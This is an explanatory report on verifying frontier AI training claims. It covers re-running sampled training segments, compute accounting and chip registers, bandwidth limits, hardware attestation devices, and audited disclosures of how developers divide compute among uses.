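The checker never receives the model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in step 5 by dividing the distance between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. A perfect match scores 0. If the developer skipped the training and recorded the same checkpoint at both ends of the segment, the score is 1.

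A segment that passes is good evidence about the code and data, because different code or data would normally lead to different weights. Adding up the segments gives evidence about the run's size. If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the example run has about 700 segments, and each should take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to repeat.

This total is meaningful only if the segments form one continuous run. The weights at the end of each segment must match those at the start of the next, and the last segment's final weights must match the finished model. The checker can confirm these matches by comparing hashes. The first segment must start from fresh random weights or from a model that has its own checked record. Otherwise, the starting weights could be the result of months of training that the developer left out of its total.

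The claim about biological sequences needs a separate test, because re-execution can show that the model learned from the committed data but not what that data contains. Searching text takes much less compute than training on it, so the trusted cluster could search the whole dataset and report only whether it found any such sequences.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n random picks are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

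1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the segments are false, 90 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%.

| False share of the run | Checks for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The number of checks barely depends on the length of the run. A checker needs about 90 to catch a 5% falsehood whether the run has 700 segments or 42,000. (Picking without repeats makes the chance of detection slightly higher, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the run.)

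Sampling is much worse at finding a single bad segment. If a developer trained on forbidden data for one hour of the example run, randomly checking 90 of its 700 segments would find that hour only about 13% of the time. Random checks therefore suit claims about the whole run, such as its size or main data sources, but are a poor way to confirm that something never happened.

The formula depends on two assumptions. The first, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that the developer cannot see any of the random draws before it has committed the whole run. A checker who wants results during training can make a separate random choice for each segment, so that one week's draws reveal nothing about the next week's.

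The second assumption is that the checker will recognise a false segment after re-running it. Suppose the tolerance is so loose that half of the false segments pass. A run with 5% false segments is then as hard to catch as one with 2.5%, and the chance that 90 checks catch it falls from 99% to 90%. The checker would need 182 checks to get back to 99%. The re-run also repeats whatever the developer's code does, including anything a reader of the code would miss. Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

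Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small models of up to about 500,000 weights. They invented part of each run and re-ran ten segments. When half of the run was false, none of the fakes passed. When 30% was false, 2% to 4% passed, close to the 3% that the formula predicts. When 10% was false, 31% to 49% passed, against a prediction of at most 35%. Most of the excess came from unlucky draws in one group of 45 runs. One fake in that group passed even though a partly false segment was among the ten re-run. The first 35 of that segment's 50 updates were genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

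They also tried to detect invented runs without repeating any training, by looking for odd patterns in the trainer's reported statistics. Each of the three detectors rated a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, little better than chance. Normal-looking training statistics from a developer are therefore weak evidence unless someone repeats some of the computation behind them.

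### From proof-of-learning to working prototypes

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the logged training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring compute to check whether large training runs comply with rules. Scher and Thiergart cite his proposal for the idea of having a verifier re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust.

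The same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed proof-of-training-data, which relies on traces that the data leaves in the model. A language model temporarily performs unusually well on text it has just trained on, so its performance at each checkpoint is evidence of its recent training data. Later papers found weaknesses in the early schemes, so passing one of these checks is not conclusive evidence that a training run was described truthfully.

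Recent work has tried to make re-execution less compute-intensive and harder to fool. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that records a quickly computed fingerprint of the weights at every update and fully repeats only about 1% of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and it detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough training data to corrupt a model. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory, increases that many developers could accept.

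The re-runs in this system take place on the trainer's own machines, supervised by a sealed program that the checker relies on. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter this program. That assumption may be good enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers certify their training runs, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake has much more reason to attack the program.

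*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where a customer pays another company to train an existing model further. A committee repeats a random sample of the work, and the company loses a deposit if it fails the check. This added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the attacks tested succeeded. However, the committee has to see the evidence it checks, and the system does not keep data private during a dispute. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept that unless the committee had a secure place to work.

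Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot recomputation system that the company is building from network taps, which copy or measure the traffic on a cable, and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo lists "training is proceeding according to some agreed training code and data" as an example of a claim that such tools could prove, but it gives no results from the pilot and does not say whether the pilot covers training as well as inference.

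Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack verification methods on them. Amodo reports that the attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a method's inventors have little reason to look hard for ways around it.

### Why a frontier run is harder to repeat

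The example run would train a model with 500 times as many weights as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests, using 100,000 chips instead of two. The prototypes show that the method works on small models, but using it on frontier models raises four further problems.

A re-run of a truthfully reported training run can differ from the original. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the chip does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A training run contains a huge number of sums, and different chips and software carry them out in different orders. Most of the differences are tiny, but they can grow from one update to the next.

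One approach is to make the re-run follow the original exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) is about controlling the differences between chips so that an auditor can use different hardware from the trainer. Su and colleagues instead measure how far honest re-runs drift apart on ten GPUs (the type of chip that most developers use for training) and reject only differences larger than that. They report that this needs about a fifth as much extra computation as exact replay, but some cheating may fit within the tolerance. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of an image model, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the top of that range is close to 1, the score for a segment that nobody computed.

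Honest developers can also fail a tolerance check. Under fixed training settings, Su and colleagues wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. If each honest segment had a 0.5% chance of failing, and failures were independent, an honest developer facing 90 checks would have a 36% chance of failing at least one. A single failure should therefore prompt a closer look before anyone accuses the developer of lying. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to do this. When two parties disagree about a computation, the procedure narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, so a referee has to repeat only that operation.

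**Reinforcement learning depends on the outside world.** Pretraining uses a fixed set of files, but during reinforcement learning the model may search the web, run programs or query a database, and the results affect what it does next. The same search may return a different page a week later, and reusing the random seed does not prevent this. The *optimizer batch replay* documentation for retrain, a small training tool, warns that even a timestamp or a temporary file name can change the model's next prompt and everything after it.

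The developer can get around this by recording the model's attempts, the tools' responses and the scores. The trusted cluster then repeats only the update to the weights, using the recorded attempts. The retrain tool can do this for a single step on a single device. But the checker then has to trust the recorded attempts. The cluster could give the model the recorded tool responses and check whether it would plausibly have written the same text, which amounts to checking individual model replies. Even that would not show that a website returned what the record contains.

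This gap matters because developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning. For example, in the large run that METR is to study at OpenAI, re-execution could confirm that OpenAI updated the weights as it reported, but it would give much weaker evidence about how the model behaved during the attempts.

**Re-running segments takes a lot of computing.** Each one-hour segment of the example run used 100,000 chips, so repeating 90 of them would take 9 million chip-hours, or about 13% of the original run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, used just as efficiently, would need more than a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

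Shorter segments are much quicker to check but require far more storage. With a checkpoint every minute, the same cluster could check 90 segments in about six days. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, including the optimiser's state, takes up roughly 14 terabytes. The run would produce about 42,000 of them, or nearly 600,000 terabytes, compared with about 10,000 terabytes for hourly checkpoints.

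Developers can reduce how much they store. Su and colleagues kept a record only at every 2,000th update, which cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000 but made each re-run correspondingly longer. Their system still caught every attack they tried. Nguyen and colleagues draw segments as training proceeds and delete the rest, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Their method requires that the developer cannot learn anything about later draws from earlier ones.

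**Rivals do not yet share a trusted cluster.** The developer needs to be sure that the cluster will not leak its weights, code or data, and the checker needs to be sure that the developer has not rigged it to always report a match. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and list building them as remaining work. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

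Several researchers have looked for arrangements that require less trust. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* is about checking a model's outputs, but two of its proposals would also suit training. Either the developer repeats the work inside an enclosure that the checker controls, or the checker repeats it inside one that the developer controls. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on several independent systems and comparing the answers, so that the two sides need to agree only on a few simple components that both can inspect.

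Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a shared cluster. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation correctly. But these proofs are slow to generate. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update to a model with 10 million weights, 100,000 times smaller than the model in the example. They consider such proofs impractical at present for routine training of large models, as do Su and colleagues.

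In a simpler voluntary arrangement to start with, an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could choose the segments and have the developer repeat them on its own machines. Rivals would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust the machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools, so watching the re-run in person would add little. The arrangement would still be better than reading logs, because the developer would have to produce checkpoints consistent with both its earlier commitment and the re-run, but a developer willing to tamper with its own cluster could deceive the auditor.

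### Existing hardware and new devices

Ordinary computers can compute the hashes, and existing AI chips can repeat the segments. Confidentiality is harder to achieve. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the results. The Oxford initiative considers this usable today, at a limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive, but thinks extremely sensitive work will require serious investment in data centre security. Work involving a frontier model's weights is probably extremely sensitive, at least when the checker is a rival.

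*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares two ways to build a full verification system. One uses the confidential computing features that chips already have, and the other puts new devices on a data centre's network cables to hash all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device. Taps would cover every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. For reinforcement learning, the taps could show what a website sent to the cluster, because the data would have been hashed on arrival.

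Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install such devices within perhaps several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty at scale are still uncertain. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Both systems they compare, including the one based on existing chips, also need continuous monitoring of the hardware and a new, neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. Overall, they judge that outsiders could not verify rules on data-centre computing if an agreement began today, but could after five years of serious effort.

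That assessment is for agreements between states, and Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that intelligence agencies use the same technology for secret work. Verification is easier when a developer lets an auditor check one commercial training run. The developer can also start keeping records before the neutral data centre exists, which matters because a trustworthy record can only be made during training. It could publish a hash of each training run now, let a public lottery choose the segments, and store the checkpoints for those segments. A checker could then re-run those segments once a suitable cluster exists.

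## Checking that no training run goes unreported

Re-executing a declared training run can confirm it, but cannot show that the developer did no others. To show that, the checker has to rule out another run at every time and place where one could have happened.

The usual way to check for unreported training runs is to take an inventory of chips. If the checker knows how many AI chips a developer has and can establish what all of them were used for, the developer has none left for a secret run. Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up hardly any space.

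A developer can evade the inventory by doing unreported work on chips the checker knows about, or by using chips the checker doesn't know about. A cheating developer will choose the less risky option, so closely monitoring known data centres achieves little if the developer can easily get chips elsewhere. The developer could also split a run between known and unknown chips, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, such as setting the limit for each at half the amount that would matter.

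### Accounting for known chips

Compute accounting means matching all of a developer's available chip-hours against its declared uses. The checker multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, then subtracts every use they can confirm, for instance by re-running the computation. The remainder must be too small for a training run of concern.

The developer with 100,000 H100 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Suppose it declares 70 million for its run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 90 million for answering customers, 30 million for experiments, and 10 million for repairs and idle time, and the checker confirms all of this. That leaves 16 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer can't have trained a second model of 10²⁶ FLOP that quarter, but it could have trained one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

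A developer can also spread a run over several quarters by pausing it and resuming from a checkpoint. Leftover chip-hours, at 16 million a quarter, would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months, so the checker has to carry them over from one quarter to the next.

A larger developer's accounts must be more precise. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes up about a third of the quarter's chip-hours in this example, which would be hard to overlook, but it would take up only about 3% for a developer with a million such chips. Better algorithms add to the problem because they let a developer do more with the same number of unaccounted chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

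The hardest number to determine is utilisation, or how efficiently the chips worked. Suppose the developer reports 40% utilisation for its declared run when the run actually reached 50%. The run then took 56 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, which leaves the developer 14 million chip-hours to use for something else. At 50% utilisation, those chip-hours provide another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The checker can close this gap by assuming that the developer is very efficient and crediting it with only 56 million chip-hours. But an honest developer that ran at 40% efficiency would then have 14 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what companies achieve in practice, which for training is already around 50%, and offering technical help to developers that fall short.

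A developer could also pad its accounts by listing the same computation twice or by declaring code with extra steps that it never ran. A checker can search for near-duplicates fairly easily, but unused steps hidden in a large program are harder to find.

### Where the numbers come from

Purchase records and cloud contracts are a good place to start because they show how many chips a developer bought or rented. Cloud companies normally bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices are already in the unit the checker needs. But invoices don't show what the customer did with the chips, and the checker could miss chips that a subsidiary or business partner rented on the developer's behalf. Some developers also have no outside supplier to ask. Google, for example, trained its early Gemini models on chips it designed, in its own data centres.

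Electricity meters show whether the chips were running. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include the power used by cooling and other equipment, which inspectors have to subtract. A meter on each server gives a more precise figure but costs much more to install. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. Chips also use power to move data, and their efficiency varies with temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. For the developer with a million chips, a variation of that size is up to two thirds of the computing needed for a run of 10²⁶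 FLOP.

Network taps could reveal traffic between chips that does not match the declared work. The taps would have to keep only a random sample, because traffic between servers can fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds and traffic between individual chips can do so in a fraction of a second. Developers may also encrypt the traffic. Even if the data is readable, nobody has yet worked out how to use it to show that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

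Measurements from inside the chips would be the most direct evidence, since many chips can count their own operations. But these measurements are only as trustworthy as the chip and the software that reads the count. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024.

Developers also use AI chips for other work, such as physics simulations, and the checker has to account for those hours. If an AI company claimed to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather forecasts, the checker should question that claim further.

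### Chips that nobody declared

A secret cluster would need only about 8,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, if they worked as efficiently as the chips in the example. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, they would need around 10 megawatts of power, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more capacity than that.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres, because an analyst studying a satellite image may struggle to tell a data centre from another industrial building, or one full of AI chips from an ordinary one. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used at the time of their report went to work other than AI. A developer could also divide its secret chips among several sites. One with 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

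The supply of chips is easier to track because fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number in a register when it leaves the factory, log every later sale, and visit a random sample of owners to confirm that the chips are at their registered locations. If a developer has 100,000 registered chips and inspectors can find only 92,000, the developer would have to explain where the other 8,000 went. The register would be least reliable for chips sold before it began, because it would depend on their owners to declare them.

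Chips might also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a warehouse across town. Someone who extracted the key could also sign replies from somewhere else.

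Staff are the other main source of information, because it takes many people to build a data centre and train a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A secret run could use a smaller team, but it would still need people to order the chips, connect the power and keep the machines running.

Baker and colleagues describe a programme that would make it easier for such people to speak up. Every relevant employee would regularly visit an office that the checker controls, so that the company could not tell from a visit who had reported something. The checker would show them part of the company's declaration and ask whether it matches what they know. An electrician who has never heard of a secret model might still notice that the declaration leaves out a building where she installed 2,000 servers. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo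 is much more restrictive than this programme.

These methods depend on how many people know about an unreported training run and how loyal they are. A company could keep the run within a small, well-paid group, and AI systems that take over engineering jobs would make the group smaller still.

### One country or two

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, mostly have in mind a cheating government that can order its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to coordinate their lies. Such a government could also hide a cluster on a military site or power it with naval reactors, which produce tens to hundreds of megawatts each.

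A company in an ordinary commercial market has much less control over the people around it. If it rents chips, the cloud provider has its own contract and usage records. If it buys them, the manufacturer, shipping company, bank and utility all have records of their own. The company can falsify its own books, but it would have to persuade several other firms to falsify theirs, and their employees would gain little by taking that risk.

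The checker can therefore use simpler evidence. If a chip designer is independent of the developer, the checker can reasonably trust the published speed of its chips, and perhaps their built-in counters. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues consider cutting chips open layer by layer to check whether the designer has lied about them. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but that an agreement between states would also need chip tracking.

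For a voluntary scheme between American developers, it might be enough for each one to let a single auditor see its chip purchases, cloud bills and data-centre electricity records. The developer would have to authorise its suppliers to answer the auditor directly, because otherwise the auditor would see only the invoices the developer chose to pass on. The scheme would be weaker abroad, where a partner could run chips for the developer under laws and contracts that give the auditor no access.

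### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues treat their six kinds of evidence as overlapping layers. Each layer alone should be able to detect false declarations, unreported work on known chips and hidden clusters, so a developer that gets past one still has to get past the others. The table gives their assessment of each layer in 2025.

| Layer | How it could reveal an unreported run | Readiness |
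|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log their own work | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough; better ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips did more than the declared work can explain | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
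| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Ready to introduce; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts conflict | Simple and well established; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages or hacking | Well established, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

A private auditor cannot use intelligence agencies, so a voluntary scheme would start with whistleblowers and interviews, backed by ordinary business records. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and supplier information only as supplements, because a determined state could forge them. These records deserve more weight for companies that deal with independent suppliers.

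The people-based layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat. A developer would need technicians to tamper with 10,000 power meters, and any of them might reveal it.

Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped about four million data-centre chips in 2023, and buying that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This expense is a reason to investigate whether simpler equipment around existing chips could do part of the job.

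### Limiting the connections between chips

Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers mostly receive and send short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. A developer could then declare that certain chips only serve customers, and an inspector could check the wiring without seeing any code or weights.

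Suppose several groups of chips are secretly training the trillion-weight model from the earlier example. Each group has its own copy of the model and learns from different text. After every update, the groups have to share what they have learned, which takes about two bytes per weight, or 2 terabytes. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds,

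or about 4.4 hours. If the model reads 16 million tokens per update, as Llama 3.1 did for much of its training, it needs about a million updates to get through 17 trillion tokens. The exchanges alone would take more than 500 years.

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, however. In a method called DiLoCo, each group makes many updates alone before it shares the combined result. With 500 updates between exchanges, a model with 150 million weights performed about as well as it did with ordinary training. In a follow-up with 125 updates between exchanges, a model with 1.1 billion weights did somewhat worse than with ordinary training. Another method compressed each exchange by a factor of 117 without harming the results, although its developers tested it only on further training of an existing model.

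Based on these experiments from 2023 and 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could probably exchange data 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller. In the example, sharing less often would cut the total exchange time from more than 500 years to about five. Compression would then cut it to about 20 days, less than the 29 days of the original run. Since chips can keep calculating while data is in transit, a link of 1 gigabit per second would no longer be much of a barrier. Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, shares the model in pieces while training continues, which makes a slow link even less of a barrier.

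The estimate is rough, because the two savings may not combine perfectly and the tests used models far smaller than frontier models. But a checker should assume that a developer with a strong motive will find further savings. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of about 1 megabit per second, a thousand times slower than the link in the example. At that speed, the exchanges would take more than 50 years even with both savings.

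A limit this low would still allow text, though perhaps not images or video. They calculate that 128 chips serving the largest version of Llama 3.1 need at most 85 kilobytes per second, about two thirds of what the link allows. Loading the model's weights through the link would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that briefly opens a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Cameras could monitor the switch, and a metal enclosure around each group could block hidden radio links. The checker would also have to make sure the developer didn't use the fast connection to exchange training updates.

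Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could have such a system ready in under two years. It would work much better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at tasks looks just like serving customers, with text going in and text coming out. A developer could have thousands of isolated groups of chips produce attempts and send them to a smaller, undeclared cluster that updates the weights. The limit would therefore work best for reducing the number of chips that could take part in pretraining, combined with a full account of what the rest were doing.

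### Chips that sign records of their work

A chip could instead keep a record that its owner cannot alter. After each job, it would sign a certificate stating which code and data the job used and what it produced. The developer might delete the certificate for a secret job, so Baker and colleagues suggest a counter inside the chip that can only go up. If the counter stands at 413 and the developer hands over 412 certificates, one is missing.

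Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding this ability with a second, simpler processor, in a design they call FlexHEG. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. Both are inside a sealed enclosure, which erases the guarantee processor's secret signing key if anyone tries to open it. Without the key, nobody can forge new records in that device's name.

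The processors can combine their records across thousands of chips, so a developer could prove that it trained a model with less than a stated amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. It could also prove that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a given set of devices, a negative claim that compute accounting can support only approximately.

The owner can use the device just to produce evidence, or let it enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run from continuing past a certain size without a licence. Petrie and colleagues would allow various parties to set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. A voluntary transparency commitment needs only evidence, and a developer would understandably be reluctant to install equipment that lets somebody else switch off its chips.

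The proof covers only the chips that have the device. A developer with 100,000 sealed chips and 10,000 ordinary ones in another building could truthfully say that it had trained nothing large on the sealed ones, so the checker would still need a chip register. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and to support only fairly simple rules. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years, and that building the same protection into the chips would take three to five years.

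Rivals may also refuse to trust any processor that the other side helped produce. The Glass Perimeter, a proposal based on a draft design by Naci Cankaya, is meant to avoid the need for such trust. All data entering or leaving a data centre would travel as light through optical fibre, and a glass splitter with no electronics would send a copy to each side's own computer. The checker's computer would stay in the building and could send out only hashes of the data, after the developer had inspected them.

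The checker would then choose outputs at random, and both sides' computers would rerun the work that produced them in a sealed room on site. If 300 outputs all matched their recorded hashes, the checker could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were false.

Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, and it is still at an early stage. A training run can last weeks without sending anything out of the building, so a developer might complete an unreported run before the checker had any output to check. The checker might detect the run later, when someone outside began to use the new model, because no declared model would reproduce its replies.

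## Reporting how computing power is divided among uses

An account of a developer's chip-hours can reveal whether any are missing. It can also show how the developer uses the rest, particularly how many go toward making its next models more capable.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of how AI might develop, proposed that companies regularly publish reports on how they divide their computing power among uses such as capability research (work that makes AI more capable), safety research and serving customers. The proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), would have outside auditors check each report. Lifland sees the disclosures as a first step toward pacing (deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability), but a company could publish them without agreeing to slow down.

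### Why pacing might depend on these reports

Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing needs these disclosures, unless it goes as far as switching the chips off. The argument has four steps:

1. To slow AI development, a scheme must limit something that goes into it, such as compute, or require safeguards that make the work less efficient.
2. A scheme based on safeguards still needs limits in reserve, for companies that fail to put the safeguards in place.
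3. A company can evade any limit or safeguard by ignoring it on compute that the auditors don't know about, or by misreporting what some of its compute is for.
4. Auditors therefore need to confirm how the company uses the compute they can see, and that it has no more elsewhere.

The first step is close to a definition of pacing, and the second is also reasonable. For example, if a rule forbade training above a certain size until a company had adequate safeguards, someone would have to check that none of its data centres was doing such training. The third step extends the problem of unreported runs to every kind of rule.

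Lifland makes a strong case for a complete inventory and log of compute, but a weaker one for dividing compute into these categories. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, an auditor needs to know the size of every large job but not whether its purpose was safety. To enforce a ban on using the newest models in-house, the auditor needs to know which model each internal job ran. Only a cap on capability research requires the auditor to sort all research by kind.

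Larsen and Dean (2026), also at the project, make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they say that limits on compute clearly need something like these disclosures, but call the disclosures only "highly desirable" for other limits and safeguards.

Lifland acknowledges that an auditor could enforce a limit without publishing anything. Publication matters more when companies act voluntarily. Larsen and Dean hope that if rivals and the public can trust a company's claim to be slowing down, other companies will feel pressure to slow down too.

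### Could notice of training runs do the same job?

Giving advance notice of large training runs is much simpler than reporting how computing power is divided, because it doesn't require developers to classify their research. If several developers also agreed to delay those runs, it might seem unnecessary to know how they used the rest of their chips.

Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, creating a "software overhang". Suppose developers postpone their next large runs by a year but continue their experiments, and algorithms become three times as efficient, the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite. When the runs start, the same chips can do what would have taken three times as much compute a year earlier, so much of the delayed progress arrives at once. In the meantime, the unused methods could leak or a foreign government could steal them.

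Recent evidence from Anthropic supports this objection. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, describes METR's findings on how fast the company's research was moving. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. An outsider who saw only the FLOP totals of Anthropic's large runs would presumably have missed most of the change.

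Notices can warn people that a powerful model is coming, but they are a poor measure of how fast a company's research is advancing. A checker would still need a complete account of the company's compute to confirm that no notice was missing.

### From a log of jobs to a public report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a four-step procedure: log the jobs, classify and total them, publish the result, and have an auditor verify it.

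A company would first build a database of every job its chips run, measured in chip-hours. The jobs fall into four types: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. For a research job, the company would record its owner, the code and datasets, the type of chip and the time. For inference, it would record the model, the tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the text, unless it has promised the customer not to keep the text.

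The log links related jobs. If an AI agent launches an experiment, for instance, the experiment's entry points back to the agent. Without these links, an auditor might see a few chip-hours of harmless-looking inference and not realise that it had started a week of capability research on thousands of other chips.

In the second step, the company adds up the hours and uses a mixture of AI and human classifiers to sort the jobs. It has to convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the conversion ratios can change the result. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 100,000 newer chips. Research takes up 67% of its compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75% if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to include the ratios.

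*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to decide which activities belong in such a total. The only openly available guidelines it identifies came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The paper's first principle is to count everything a project uses.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the finished report with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

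| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capability work** | **66%** | **20%** |

Idle chips include spares, chips out of service and new racks the company hasn't started using. The example has no row for inference for the company's own use. This presumably falls under the two research categories, since Dean and Larsen divide it by whether it advances capabilities.

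The percentages would be misleading without the total amount of compute. If a company cuts capability work from 66% to 22% of its compute while tripling its number of chips, it still uses as much compute for capability work as before. A useful report would state the total compute in H100-equivalent hours along with the percentages.

In the third step, the company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would explain the company's method, list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish these reports through a channel where false statements carry penalties.

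If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 independent picks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. However, readers would have to recognise the project from the company's own description. The sample also wouldn't reveal research disguised as service to customers, because those jobs are in a different category.

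In the fourth step, a third-party auditor checks that the report is true and complete.

### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about capability research on compute outside the company's own accounts and capability work that the company miscategorises. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because staff who need to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

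One remedy is for the company to state in each report that it is doing neither of the first two things. A company that left either one out would then be making a specific false statement, much like falsely declaring in a quarterly statement that it plans no large training run. Dean and Larsen think this would make chief executives and boards investigate their own companies more carefully before signing.

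With stronger auditing, they estimate, the error could stay at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. Companies have yet to build the system this estimate assumes, so nobody has measured the error in a working audit.

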